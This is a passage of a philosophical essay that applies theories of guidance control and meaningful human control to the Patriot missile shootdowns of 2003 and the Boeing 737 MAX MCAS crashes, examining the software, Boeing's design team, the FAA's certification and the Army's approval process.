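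People in the two cases had different reasons to act, depending on their roles. The airmen's presence was a reason for the crew to hold fire and for whoever set the criteria to tighten them. A pilot's role is to keep the aircraft flying, and an engineer's is to make sure that one broken part does not prevent that. But the software failed to respond to any of these reasons, so sorting them by role identifies several people whose reasons went untracked and does not show which of them was responsible. The proposal also concerns a person who sets out in advance what the system should pursue and avoid, and neither the Patriot crews nor the pilots had written such instructions for their machines. The accidents therefore best fit Veluwenkamp's third option, in which the software did not respond properly and finding out who is responsible needs a separate inquiry.

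### Why software cannot own what it does

Ownership depends on what an agent believes about the effects of her choices and about how others may fairly react to them. The Patriot's computer and MCAS had no such beliefs. Better sensors or rules would not have given them any, so even a perfect classifier would have failed the ownership condition.

Fischer and Ravizza ask whether a mechanism belongs to the agent. A program could belong to a person in their sense, but identifying that person requires looking beyond the program to whoever accepted responsibility for relying on it. If the software is the whole mechanism, it has no agent to belong to, and nobody had guidance control of the four outcomes.

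Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate such reliance with someone who settles an important question by tossing a coin. That person knows the process is random and cannot blame the coin for the result. Their decision to use the coin was responsive to reasons, even though the coin itself is not. The same could be true of someone who chose to rely on MCAS or the Patriot's automatic mode, if they knew as much about the software as the coin tosser knows about the coin.

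### Whether the software carries out its designers' decisions

A natural reply is that software makes no decisions of its own and only carries out those its designers made earlier. Bergstra and Burgess describe an algorithm as "a bundle of design decisions" about how a system should react under certain conditions. If an algorithm is nothing more than that, the designers controlled the launch and the dive the way someone who sets a trap controls its closing.

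The reply is right that people wrote the rules and may be answerable for them. But the rules also apply to situations those people never considered. There is no sign that anyone at Boeing decided that MCAS should lower the nose when a vane indicated 74.5 degrees. The control law had no upper limit on the readings it would accept, so it applied to that one too. Bergstra and Burgess themselves warn against saying that an algorithm determines what a system does, because the system's behavior also depends on data that arrive while it runs.

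An engineer at one of the Patriot's main contractors told Hawley that the rules for its automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles. Safeguard worked at the edge of space, where there was much less to confuse with a target, and its designers did not decide how the rules should treat a Navy aircraft over Karbala. Army commanders also shaped the outcome by combining the automatic mode with launchers on standby.

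The theory of meaningful human control does not support the reply either. According to *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, an engineer who developed software, or a policymaker who regulated its use, might count as controlling a system and as partly responsible for it, but only if the system meets the tracking condition. These systems did not meet it. If the designers were responsible, it was because of what they knew and could have changed while writing the rules. They could read a test report and respond to it, which the finished rules could not do. Judging the designers on that basis means choosing a mechanism other than the software.

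### The redesign of MCAS

On 18 November 2020 the FAA approved a new version of MCAS. Boeing had made three main changes, which show what it takes to make such a mechanism more responsive.

Each flight control computer now receives readings from both angle-of-attack vanes. If the readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time with the flaps up, the software disables MCAS for the rest of the flight and alerts the crew. Boeing chose this threshold to allow for the sensors' tolerances and for normal differences in airflow between the two sides of the nose. The readings differed by about 21 degrees on the Lion Air flight and about 60 on the Ethiopian one, so the new software would have disabled MCAS on both flights.

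When the readings are close enough, the software takes the middle value of the two readings and its own previous result. Suppose the left vane reads a steady 5 degrees while a fault makes the right one swing between 3 and 7. If the previous result was 5, the new result is always 5.

MCAS now activates only once per event, and only if the angle of attack rises from below the threshold to above it after the flaps are up and the pilot is flying by hand. A vane already stuck at a high reading, as the Ethiopian aircraft's was, could not trigger it. The pilot's trim switches now pause MCAS without resetting it, and its movements in one event can total no more than a single command, at most 2.5 degrees. When the angle of attack falls again, MCAS removes only the trim it added after the pilot's last input, so the pilot's own adjustment remains.

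One change limits how far MCAS can move the stabiliser. The software compares the stabiliser's position with where it was when MCAS first activated, and disables MCAS before the difference becomes too large for the pilots to overcome with the control column. Boeing states that MCAS can never command more stabiliser movement than the crew can counteract by pulling back. The FAA does not expect the limit to take effect, because of the other two changes.

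Only some of these changes make MCAS more responsive to reasons. The comparison gives it a new fact to respond to, and the new treatment of the trim switches lets the pilot's judgement affect MCAS for longer than five seconds. The limit makes a mistaken activation survivable, and so protects the pilots' control when the software is wrong, but the only part of the pilots' situation it makes MCAS sensitive to is the stabiliser's position.

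The redesigned software still relies on vane readings as a proxy for the aircraft's actual angle of attack. When the two vanes disagree, the software can detect that one is wrong but not which, so it disables MCAS. Two vanes that were wrong by similar amounts would pass the comparison. If the aircraft detects an electrical fault in one sensor, MCAS continues to operate using only the other, just as the original MCAS used only one. The FAA accepted this because a second, independent failure on the same flight is extremely improbable and could produce only one activation.

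Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* emphasises how little in MCAS had to change to make a mistaken activation harmless. That fairly describes the rules, but the FAA spent more than 60,000 hours reviewing, testing and certifying the changes. Leeham News also notes that the aircraft can fly without MCAS. The FAA still requires it because the control column would otherwise feel lighter near a stall than the regulations allow.

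The FAA wanted the MAX to remain safe after a stabiliser failure without depending on how quickly the pilots carried out an emergency procedure, whereas the Defense Science Board wanted Patriot operators to take a larger part in each engagement. These opposite remedies make sense because a second vane could supply most of what MCAS had lacked, but much of what the Patriot battery lacked in 2003 was information about friendly aircraft that other people had.

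## The design team as the mechanism

People at Boeing and in the Patriot programme wrote the software's rules years before the accidents. Unlike the rules, these people could read a test report and change their minds. Their team's way of making decisions, including its procedures for raising concerns and approving changes, is therefore a better candidate for a mechanism that responds to reasons. As before, the verdicts on control come from applying the philosophers' conditions to investigators' findings.

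The main source on Boeing is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation. Its tone is often prosecutorial, but most of its evidence comes from Boeing's own emails and documents and from interviews with managers of the MAX programme.

### Why Boeing gave MCAS more power

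In 2011, under pressure from a more fuel-efficient Airbus A320, Boeing believed it had no time to design a new aircraft, so it fitted larger engines to the 737. These changed how the aircraft handled at high angles of attack. In a tight, high-speed turn that the FAA requires as a test, pilots felt the control column's resistance slacken as they pulled, which the regulations do not allow. Boeing's engineers considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, but these did not solve the problem, so the engineers chose MCAS.

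The first version of MCAS worked only at high speed and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. During flight testing, Boeing found that the aircraft also handled badly near a stall at low speed. On 30 March 2016 Keith Leverkuhn, the general manager of the MAX programme, and Michael Teal, its chief project engineer, approved a redesign that let MCAS operate at low speed too. The stabiliser has less effect at low speed, so MCAS had to move it further, and the limit rose to 2.5 degrees. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing did not then re-evaluate the system or analyse what would happen if one or more parts failed.

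### The assumption about pilots

Boeing rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic" on the scale that manufacturers use. Regulations allow a single failure to have a major effect but not a catastrophic one, so MCAS could depend on one vane only if the rating was right. That required pilots to correct the movement quickly, and federal guidelines were based on the assumption that they would respond within four seconds.

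In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation of an early, weaker version of MCAS in a simulator, and called the result "catastrophic". According to Boeing's hazard assessment, the pilot could not stop the aircraft from gaining too much speed. The version that entered service moved the stabiliser about 1.1 units in four seconds and its full 2.5 units in a little over nine, so a pilot who took ten seconds to respond would have had to undo the whole movement.

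The committee takes the session as evidence that even a test pilot needed more than ten seconds to diagnose the problem. Boeing's own document calls it a "slow reaction time scenario", which could also mean that the pilot delayed on purpose. If so, Boeing learned only what would happen if pilots were slow, not that they would be. Either way, its engineers knew that the safety of the design depended on a pilot reacting within a few seconds. Boeing never gave the result to the FAA, the airlines or their pilots, and the committee accepts that no rule required it to.

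Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond to MCAS both quickly and completely, and neither assumption held for two of the pilots on the accident flights. Of the Ethiopian captain's first two MCAS activations and the four that the Lion Air first officer faced, only two ended within four seconds. Both men were responding by pulling on the column, and when they used the trim switches they usually released them too soon.

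### Keeping pilots out of the simulator

Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to move to the MAX after a short computer course, without simulator training. Simulator time is expensive for airlines, and Boeing had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if Southwest's pilots could not fly the old and new models interchangeably.

This aim affected how Boeing described MCAS. At a meeting in June 2013, Boeing employees planned to present it as an addition to Speed Trim, an automatic function that 737 pilots already knew, because, according to the minutes, emphasising a new function might mean "a greater certification and training impact". A Boeing employee whom the FAA had authorised to act on its behalf agreed with the plan.

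On 30 March 2016, hours after Leverkuhn and Teal approved the more powerful MCAS, Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew operations manual. The FAA agreed without knowing about the redesign. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not tell whether anyone had coordinated the approval and the request.

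Boeing had also dropped a 2012 idea for a cockpit light that would come on if MCAS failed to activate. The light would have stayed dark on both accident flights, because MCAS activated as its designers intended, but pilots would have learned from it that the system existed. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the committee that the pilots needed a display showing each activation and its effect on the trim.

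### Warnings inside Boeing

Several Boeing employees identified the faults that later contributed to the crashes:

- In December 2015 an authorised representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single angle-of-attack sensor.
- In June 2016, after a test flight on which MCAS had worked against the pilot's trimming, an authorised representative raised concerns about it, including the effect of false sensor readings. Colleagues, especially test pilots, discounted them.
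- After the same flight, another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague thought not, but added that a pilot who kept fighting MCAS could gradually end up with the aircraft far out of trim.

The last reply accurately describes what happened on both accident flights. Boeing also required that MCAS not interfere with recovery from a dive, but it did so both times.

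Boeing responded similarly to the missing "AOA DISAGREE" alert. It had tested the display software in July 2015 without noticing that the alert depended on an optional indicator. It discovered the problem in August 2017, five months after the FAA certified the MAX, but postponed the fix and kept delivering aircraft without a working alert.

### Running the test on Boeing

The test keeps the way Boeing made design decisions the same and varies the reasons for changing the aircraft. Much of this variation actually occurred, because the same programme faced several such reasons within a few years.

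| Reason to change the design | What Boeing did |
|---|---|
| The column felt too light in a high-speed turn | Added MCAS |
| Handling near a stall at low speed did not meet the requirements | Made MCAS more powerful |
| A slow response to MCAS could be catastrophic (2012) | Kept relying on a quick response |
| MCAS depended on one vane (2015) | Kept one vane |
| Repeated activations could put the aircraft far out of trim (2016) | Let MCAS keep reactivating |
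| The disagreement alert did not work on most aircraft (2017) | Postponed the correction |

Boeing's employees recognised every reason in the table. The reasons form an understandable pattern, and several are moral because they concern the lives of the people aboard, so the team was regularly receptive. It was also at least weakly reactive, since it changed the design for the first two reasons. On Fischer and Ravizza's definition, that makes the mechanism moderately reasons-responsive, so the team had control over the decisions about MCAS and used it badly. The team resembles Matilda, who admits she ought to stop dancing when her mother is hurt but would stop only for money.

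The team acted when the aircraft would otherwise have failed a certification requirement, but not when an employee had only identified a danger. This pattern fits the committee's view that cost and schedule pressure drove the programme, although six cases cannot prove it.

The verdict depends on the weakest part of the theory, the claim that a mechanism able to react to one reason can react to any. Boeing's response to certification problems may not show that it could respond to warnings from its own engineers, but its work on the KC-46, a tanker it builds for the US Air Force, is evidence that it could. According to the Air Force, Boeing had made a version of MCAS for that plane that compared two sensors and gave priority to the pilot's inputs, so the company was able to make the safer choice. This shows that the MAX team was able to as well only if two teams in one company count as the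 same kind of mechanism, and Fischer and Ravizza offer only intuition to settle that.

A published verdict on Boeing's engineers and managers concerns ethics, not control. In the Blog of the APA's *The Ethical Failures Behind the Boeing Disasters*, which appeared on the American Philosophical Association's site soon after the second crash, the philosopher Martin Peterson tentatively concludes that some of them acted unethically. He argues that:

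- charging extra for a display that would reveal a faulty sensor breaks the engineer's duty to put public safety first;
- pilots could not consent to a system that took control from them, because nobody had told them about it;
- Boeing should have supported grounding the aircraft right after the second crash, without waiting for proof of the cause.

The first of these charges needs correcting, because Boeing had meant the alert to be standard and disabled it by mistake. Boeing deserves criticism instead for continuing to deliver aircraft after it discovered the mistake. The argument about consent is the strongest, since Boeing chose to remove MCAS from the manual.

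### Who at Boeing knew enough

On the opposing reading, Boeing as a whole had the information but no one person did. If that is right, nobody meets the tracing condition, and Boeing closely resembles Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example of informed programmers and uninformed commanders.

Teal is the most obvious candidate because he approved the redesign. He had relied on the programme's engineers, none of whom he supervised, and said that "none of them worked for me but all of them worked for me." He told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that he had not known that MCAS used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a slow response in the simulator had been catastrophic.

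But the condition also covers a person who was in a position to understand. The simulator result appears in a Boeing requirements document dated 30 March 2016, the day Teal approved the redesign. He could have asked what triggered MCAS and how often, and it was his job to approve the answers. His defence is that nobody can check every detail of an airliner, so a chief engineer has to trust specialists as a pilot has to trust mechanics. This defence is fair for most parts of an aircraft, but weaker for software that moves the stabiliser without the pilot's command, especially when he was deciding whether to let it move the stabiliser further.

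The authorised representative who raised concerns in June 2016 is a better candidate in terms of knowledge. He knew that MCAS could work against the pilot and that false readings could affect it. Raising the matter also showed that he regarded it as his concern. He may not have known about the simulator session, and he lacked the authority to change the design, but he could have told the FAA and did not. His colleagues' reassurance may reduce his blame without changing what he was in a position to understand.

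The tracing condition is not met if it strictly requires one person to have both the full picture and the power to act on it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's wording supports a looser reading, under which Teal probably meets the condition and the representative may too. But almost any senior manager is in a position to find out almost anything, so the looser reading is useful only if it also requires that the person had a reason to inquire. The redesign Teal was approving gave him one.

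### Whether Boeing itself can be the agent

If the knowledge was spread among many people, the agent may be the company. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that an organisation can be an agent in its own right, with views that differ from its members'. Their argument starts from a problem with voting. Suppose three engineers must decide whether MCAS needs a second vane, and agree that it does only if a vane could fail in service and pilots might not correct the result. The votes below are invented.

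| | A vane could fail | Pilots might not correct it | MCAS needs a second vane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Engineer B | Yes | No | No |
| Engineer C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each engineer's views are consistent, but most of the engineers accept each reason for a second vane and most reject the vane itself. List and Pettit proved that no procedure, majority voting included, can guarantee complete and consistent group views if it accepts any consistent set of individual views and treats all members and all questions alike. To be consistent, a group must sometimes adopt as its own a view that most of its members reject, for instance by voting only on the reasons and then drawing the conclusion from them.

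List and Pettit say that others can hold a group agent responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, has the understanding and evidence to judge its options, and has the control to choose between them. Boeing clearly faced such a choice and could have used both vanes. Its understanding is harder to establish, because different employees held different pieces of the evidence and its procedures did not bring them together. But if that made Boeing too little of an agent to be responsible, a company could escape responsibility by keeping its departments from sharing what they knew.

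List and Pettit answer that holding an imperfectly organised group responsible can give it a reason to become better organised, much as parents treat children as responsible before they fully are. This resembles Fischer and Ravizza's account of how a person comes to own a mechanism through moral education. List and Pettit's argument is a good reason to treat Boeing as responsible, but it does not show that Boeing already had guidance control in 2016.

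Treating the company as an agent need not excuse its employees. List and Pettit compare a group and its members to a sealed flask of boiling water that cracks. One molecule breaks the glass, but the boiling made it almost certain that some molecule would. If any other chief engineer working under Boeing's procedures would also have approved the redesign, those procedures controlled the outcome in a way Teal did not. He still made the decision, so he is responsible for his part in it.

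### The Patriot's designers

The same test gives a different result for the Patriot, whose designers and users were further apart. The Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, in which a human gave permission to start and the computer then ran almost the whole battle. According to Hawley, the Patriot's developers included the mode because it already existed and might be useful in some Cold War situations. In studies that began in the late 1970s, he and his colleagues found it unsuitable against aircraft because its rules could not handle ambiguous cases. When the Army first fielded the Patriot in 1984, it instructed units not to use automatic mode, so at that stage the people responsible had recognised the right reason and acted on it.

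The Army changed its practice after it began upgrading the Patriot in 1988 to engage ballistic missiles, and crews used automatic mode against Iraqi missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. The Army came out of the war confident in the system despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning about automatic mode and argued the point with the people developing the system and its training, without effect. After the 2003 shootdowns, a senior technical specialist on the Army's investigation told him that the paper had "predicted everything". This is Hawley's own account, so some caution is reasonable, but the Defense Science Board independently identified the same excessive trust in the software.

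Hawley blames part of the failure on the way the US military develops weapons. Officials fix detailed requirements at the start, and the project then moves through development, testing and fielding. He calls this an "irreversible waterfall" because information flows only one way. Most serious testing comes near the end, when there is rarely money or time to redesign the weapon if testers find a fault.

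The Patriot's design process is receptive but much less reactive than Boeing's. It still meets the weak requirement, since the Army tried to correct the misclassifications with software upgrades and added the Weapon Safe setting after 2003. But Boeing's designers were already rewriting MCAS in 2016 when the most serious warnings reached them, while the Patriot's process made it hard to act on any warning. Boeing's team therefore had more control over the fault it left in place.

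The generic criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which led the computer to mistake the Tornado for one, also show how neither designers nor users may end up taking responsibility. Broad criteria make sense when engineers do not know where a battery will fight, because a crew that fails to recognise such a missile may die. The Army had reason to narrow them only once it knew it would be fighting Iraq, whose weapons it had studied. Engineers could reasonably expect the Army to adjust the criteria for the war, while commanders could reasonably expect them to be right already. If both did so, neither took responsibility for the criteria used in Kuwait.

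### Whether the decision was too remote

Fischer and Ravizza assess the mechanism that actually produces an outcome. A decision made in March 2016 may seem too remote to have produced a dive in October 2018, because in between a Florida workshop rebuilt the faulty sensor, a mechanic installed it, an engineer released the aircraft and the pilots struggled with the trim.

Boeing's deliberation did not itself move the stabiliser on the day, as the objection says, but the design decision was an act with its own mechanism, and the crashes were among its consequences. Control over a consequence requires that a different act would have led to a different outcome. Here it would have. If Boeing had designed MCAS to compare the two vanes, as it does now, the system would have switched itself off on both flights, whatever the workshop, the mechanics and the pilots did.

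Time matters mainly because it makes consequences harder to foresee. Boeing's engineers had foreseen a false reading, a slow pilot and a large mistrim. In October 2022 Reed O'Connor, the federal judge in Boeing's criminal case, ruled that the deaths were "a reasonably foreseeable consequence" of Boeing's conspiracy to defraud the government, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Paul Cassell on Boeing Jeffrey Epstein and Remedies for Not Conferring*. He was deciding whether the victims' families had rights under a crime victims' law, and the conduct at issue was deception rather than design. Still, the ruling somewhat supports the view that a gap of several years does not break the connection.

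The objection applies much more strongly to Safeguard's engineers, who worked some 30 years before the invasion of Iraq and could not have foreseen how the Army would use their rules. A different choice by them probably would not have saved either aircraft, since the Army needed some automatic mode against ballistic missiles and would likely have obtained one elsewhere. The Army's decision to rely on the mode after 1991 is a better place to look for control, because the people who made that decision had Hawley's warning.

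### The criminal case against Boeing

In January 2021 the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two Boeing employees had intentionally misled the FAA about the changes to MCAS. On the same day, prosecutors filed a deferred prosecution agreement that would suspend the charge while Boeing met certain conditions. In it, Boeing admitted responsibility for the acts in the charge. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, summarises the case in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026).

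Neither the charge nor the admission covered the decision to use one vane or the assumption about pilots' reactions. In its summary, the appeals court attributes the crashes to pilots' unfamiliarity with the changes to MCAS. That fits a case about withheld information, but the accident investigators gave a much broader account of the causes.

Forkner was the only person prosecutors tried. His lawyers argued that he was a scapegoat and that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the expansion of MCAS. In March 2022 a federal jury in Texas acquitted him of all four counts of wire fraud. The acquittal shows only that prosecutors did not prove his guilt beyond reasonable doubt, but it makes Boeing's admission look odd, because American law normally makes a company guilty through the acts of its employees, and nobody has been convicted of the fraud for which Boeing accepted responsibility.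 List and Pettit's theory would allow the company to be responsible in its own right, but the prosecutors did not make that argument.

Boeing's admission resembles the act of taking responsibility that Fischer and Ravizza require for ownership. But it came after the crashes and under threat of prosecution, and ownership has to exist when the agent acts. Boeing also pleaded not guilty at a hearing in January 2023, according to the Justice Department. A better argument for ownership is that an aircraft manufacturer knows when it starts designing an aircraft that people will hold it answerable for crashes its designs cause.

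The victims' families tried to overturn the 2021 agreement because prosecutors had negotiated it without telling them. O'Connor ruled in February 2023 that the Justice Department had violated their right to confer, but that he had no power to change the agreement's terms. Later that year, the appeals court ruled that it was too early to intervene. In May 2024 the Department declared that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to run an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but the deal collapsed when O'Connor did not approve it, Fortune (2025) reported.

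In May 2025 Boeing and the government signed a non-prosecution agreement that, according to the Fifth Circuit, required $1.1 billion in fines and remedial measures. Prosecutors then asked O'Connor to dismiss the charge, arguing that a jury might spare Boeing any further punishment. He dismissed it in November 2025. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he called the families' arguments compelling but held that under case law he could not refuse merely because he disagreed with the government about the public interest.

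The appeals court rejected the families' challenges on 31 March 2026. It held that their objection to the 2021 agreement no longer mattered, because Boeing's breach had released the government from it, and that the court had no jurisdiction to review the merits of the dismissal. Paul Cassell, a lawyer for the families, complained in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that the same court had called their challenge premature in 2023 and now called it too late. The two rulings confirm that sequence. In May 2026 the court declined to rehear the case (Curley, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026). The charge against Boeing remains dismissed, though the 2025 agreement allows prosecutors to bring it again if Boeing breaks the terms.

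## The approving institution as the mechanism

Boeing's engineers changed MCAS when the aircraft would otherwise have failed a certification requirement, but not when a colleague had only identified a danger. The FAA wrote those requirements and decided whether the MAX met them, so it supplied many of the reasons Boeing's team acted on. No body outside the American military gave the Patriot a comparable approval. The nearest counterparts were the Army and the commanders in the field. The Army wrote the doctrine (its official instructions on how to fight), trained the crews and tested the system, while the commanders set the rules of engagement and planned the airspace. The verdicts on control again come from applying the philosophers' conditions to the investigators' findings.

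### How the FAA delegates certification

American law lets the FAA delegate parts of its certification work to qualified private persons. Under its Organization Designation Authorization programme, the FAA gives this authority to a manufacturer, whose employees approve documents and decide whether parts of the design comply with the regulations. The authorised representatives who questioned MCAS in 2015 and 2016 were Boeing employees acting for the FAA under this arrangement.

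For the 737 MAX, the process went as follows:

1. Boeing applied for certification in June 2012. The MAX was a new version of an aircraft that the FAA had first approved in 1967, so Boeing had to show compliance only for the parts it changed and the parts those changes affected. Some of the 1967 requirements still applied.
2. The FAA office that oversees Boeing decided which approvals to keep and which to delegate. It delegated a high percentage.
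3. Boeing's authorised employees handled the delegated approvals. The FAA office supervised them and handled the rest.
4. The FAA approved the first MAX on 8 March 2017.

The most detailed outside assessment of this process is the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), which the FAA commissioned after the second crash. Christopher Hart, a former chairman of the NTSB, led a team of 28 others from the FAA, NASA, and the aviation authorities of eight other countries and the European Union. None of the team's FAA members had worked on certifying the MAX.

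The reviewers thought that delegation, which most aviation authorities practise, could be safe even on a large scale if the regulator stayed involved. They concluded that the FAA had not. Its office had to both supervise Boeing's employees and make its own findings, probably with too few specialists, and some of its engineers knew little about key technical aspects of the MAX. The FAA's limited involvement and "inadequate awareness" of MCAS left it unable to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying the software were good enough. The reviewers also heard of undue pressure on Boeing's authorised employees, and recommended that these employees be able to talk to FAA engineers without fear of punishment.

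### Who at the FAA knew about the stronger MCAS

The Transportation Department's inspector general, who audits the FAA, published a timeline of the 737 MAX certification in June 2020. Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents that explained the change to MCAS. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the staff who decided how much training pilots would need told the auditors that they had not known about it.

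The Joint Authorities Technical Review helps explain why the knowledge did not spread. Boeing and the FAA had not kept the certification documents up to date as MCAS changed. Boeing's submissions were long and fragmented, and none included an evaluation of MCAS as a complete function. Boeing had also removed MCAS from the draft pilots' manual, so the FAA board that assesses training did not fully know what the system did.

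The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure gave a harsher explanation, attributing the FAA's "grossly insufficient oversight" to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to supervise. Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reports that the committee's Republicans called the staff's report "partisan". Staff shortages and scattered documents could have produced the same ignorance without bias towards Boeing, but they do not explain the reported pressure on Boeing's authorised employees. That pressure suggests that the delegated part of the process was not independent of the company.

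Whether the FAA recognised the danger therefore depends on who counts as part of it. If the mechanism consists only of the agency's own certification engineers, the FAA did not recognise that MCAS had become more powerful. If it includes the people who acted for the agency at Boeing, the FAA recognised in 2015 that MCAS might be vulnerable to a single sensor failure, and in 2016 that MCAS could work against the pilot's trim.

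There is a good argument for the wider boundary: the FAA relied on its representatives' findings as if they were its own, so their doubts should count as its own too. The argument for the narrower boundary is that the doubts never reached anyone who could withhold the certificate. On that view, the FAA resembles Tony, who cannot recognise one person's pain. But the FAA had decided how much to delegate and how many specialists to employ, so its inability to see the problem resulted from its own earlier choices, as a drunk driver's impairment results from the choice to drink.

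### Compliance and safety

Even a well-informed FAA might have approved MCAS, because some of the mistaken assumptions were its own. Boeing assumed that a pilot would immediately trim away heavy control forces, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review traced this assumption to an FAA advisory circular, which tells manufacturers how they can show compliance. The reviewers also wanted the FAA to update its guidance on how quickly pilots notice and respond to failures. They found that the agency had very few specialists in how people interact with machines.

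Hart wrote in his covering letter that, as aircraft systems become more complex, complying with every regulation does not necessarily make an aircraft safe. Boeing and the FAA had both suggested that the MAX's certification complied with the rules, and the House staff argued that two crashes of a compliant aircraft proved the regulatory system "fundamentally flawed". That argument holds only if the aircraft was compliant, which is not certain. The international reviewers questioned how Boeing and the FAA had applied several regulations to the MAX, including those on stall demonstrations and the flight manual, and asked the FAA to check again.

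A process that checks only for compliance is, in the test's terms, receptive to one kind of reason. It can detect that a control column feels too light, because a regulation covers that, but it has trouble detecting a danger that no regulation describes. This may be why Boeing's team responded to some reasons and not others, in a pattern that matched the FAA's.

### The emergency directive

The FAA issued its emergency directive on 7 November 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash. It required airlines to add instructions to the flight manual for dealing with a runaway stabiliser, but it did not mention MCAS. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cites a New York Times report that an FAA manager told engineers at the last minute to remove the only reference to it. Stephen Dickson, who headed the FAA when the committee asked about the omission, explained that an unfamiliar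 name might have confused pilots in an emergency, when recognising a runaway stabiliser mattered more than diagnosing MCAS.

Endsley, the former Air Force chief scientist, disagreed. She told the committee that the directive gave pilots a long list of symptoms that did not point clearly to an MCAS failure and differed from the usual symptoms of a runaway stabiliser. The directive also required no training.

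Dickson's reasoning fits the first 40 seconds after MCAS activated on the Ethiopian flight, when the crew identified the right procedure, but it fits what followed much less well. Pilots who knew that a sensor fault could make the software move the stabiliser repeatedly would have had more reason to fear switching the power back on.

Three days after the directive, Boeing sent airlines a message that described MCAS, including its repeated activations. According to the committee, many airlines had asked for this information, and most MAX pilots learned from the message that MCAS existed. On 27 November, Boeing officials met the union that represents American Airlines pilots. One official denied that MCAS depended on a single point of failure, arguing that "the function and trained pilot are part of the system". The committee thought the FAA shared this view.

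If the pilot was part of the system, as the official's remark implies, then the FAA had approved a design in which the pilot was the only backup for a failed vane, and had agreed to remove the information the pilot needed from the manual. The directive gave pilots a procedure for that role but still did not tell them what they were backing up.

### The risk estimate and the grounding

In December 2018 FAA staff estimated that MCAS would cause about 15 fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not correct it. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. The public learned of the estimate a year later, at a House hearing.

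A rough calculation shows how both could seem reasonable at once. If the 15 accidents were spread evenly over 30 years and a fleet of 5,000 aircraft, about as many as Boeing had orders for, each aircraft would have an accident once every 10,000 years on average. Airlines then had only about 350, so waiting a year for new software carried roughly a 1 in 30 chance of another crash.

That risk is small by one comparison and large by another. The Joint Authorities Technical Review gives a worldwide average of one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. If each MAX made 1,500 flights a year, the ordinary chance of a crash somewhere in the fleet was about 1 in 5, and the estimated risk added fairly little to that. But certification allows a catastrophic failure only about once in a billion flight hours. If each aircraft flew 3,000 hours a year, the estimate implied one every 30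 million hours, more than 30 times as often.

The estimate was also hard to reconcile with the Lion Air crash, which happened seventeen months after the MAX's first passenger flight. For most of that time the fleet was much smaller than 350, and at the estimated rate, the chance of an MCAS crash in those months was less than 2 per cent. One accident is not enough to calculate a reliable rate, but this one was a reason to suspect that the true rate was far higher.

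After the second crash, regulators in China and Europe grounded the MAX before the FAA did. The FAA acted on 13 March 2019, three days after the accident, citing evidence from the wreckage and satellite data that the two flights were similar. The international reviewers later recommended that the FAA reconsider how it analyses risk and chooses interim measures after a fatal accident. The FAA (2021) listed the reliance on one angle-of-attack sensor first among the MAX's safety issues and the repeated MCAS commands second.

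In the winter of 2018–19, the FAA's managers recognised the danger and the agency issued the directive, but they did not treat the danger as a sufficient reason to ground the fleet. Nobody has shown that they thought they ought to ground it and decided not to, so their case is not quite like that of Matilda, who admits that she ought to stop dancing and carries on. Their failure was mainly one of receptivity, in how they weighed a fact that they had in front of them.

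On Fischer and Ravizza's definition, the FAA still had guidance control over the decision to let the MAX fly, because in March 2019 it used the same process to recognise a sufficient reason to ground the aircraft, and grounded it for that reason. Ignorance is also less of an excuse for the FAA than for anyone else in the two cases. By December 2018 the agency knew how MCAS worked, knew that the system had probably contributed to a crash, and had a written forecast of more crashes.

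### The Army as the Patriot's approver

The Patriot did receive approval, but each part came from a different group. Army doctrine set out when crews should use automatic mode, Army schools taught them to trust it, and Army testers assessed the software. The rules of engagement allowed crews to fire in self-defence at an anti-radiation missile, and airspace planners sent the Tornado towards Ali Al Salem without considering where the Patriots were. Nobody was responsible for approving the combination of loose criteria, unreliable IFF, an isolated battery and that route.

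An outside certifier might have asked about the combination. One reason to doubt this is that the FAA certified the 737 MAX without anyone there evaluating MCAS as a whole.

The Army's clearest warning was *The Human Side of Automation*, a paper Hawley wrote in 1992. He was working on a project about automation in air-defence command at Fort Bliss, and the research he read for it convinced him that the Army was heading for trouble. But the project ended late that year, he moved on to other work, and the paper wasn't published until 2005.

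According to Hawley, the Army did the opposite, reducing both the experience and the training of its Patriot crews. Later operational tests produced some of the kinds of incident he had warned about, but the Army did not change course. Twelve years after writing the paper, Hawley himself gave a copy to the officer who led the Army's inquiry into the 2003 shootdowns.

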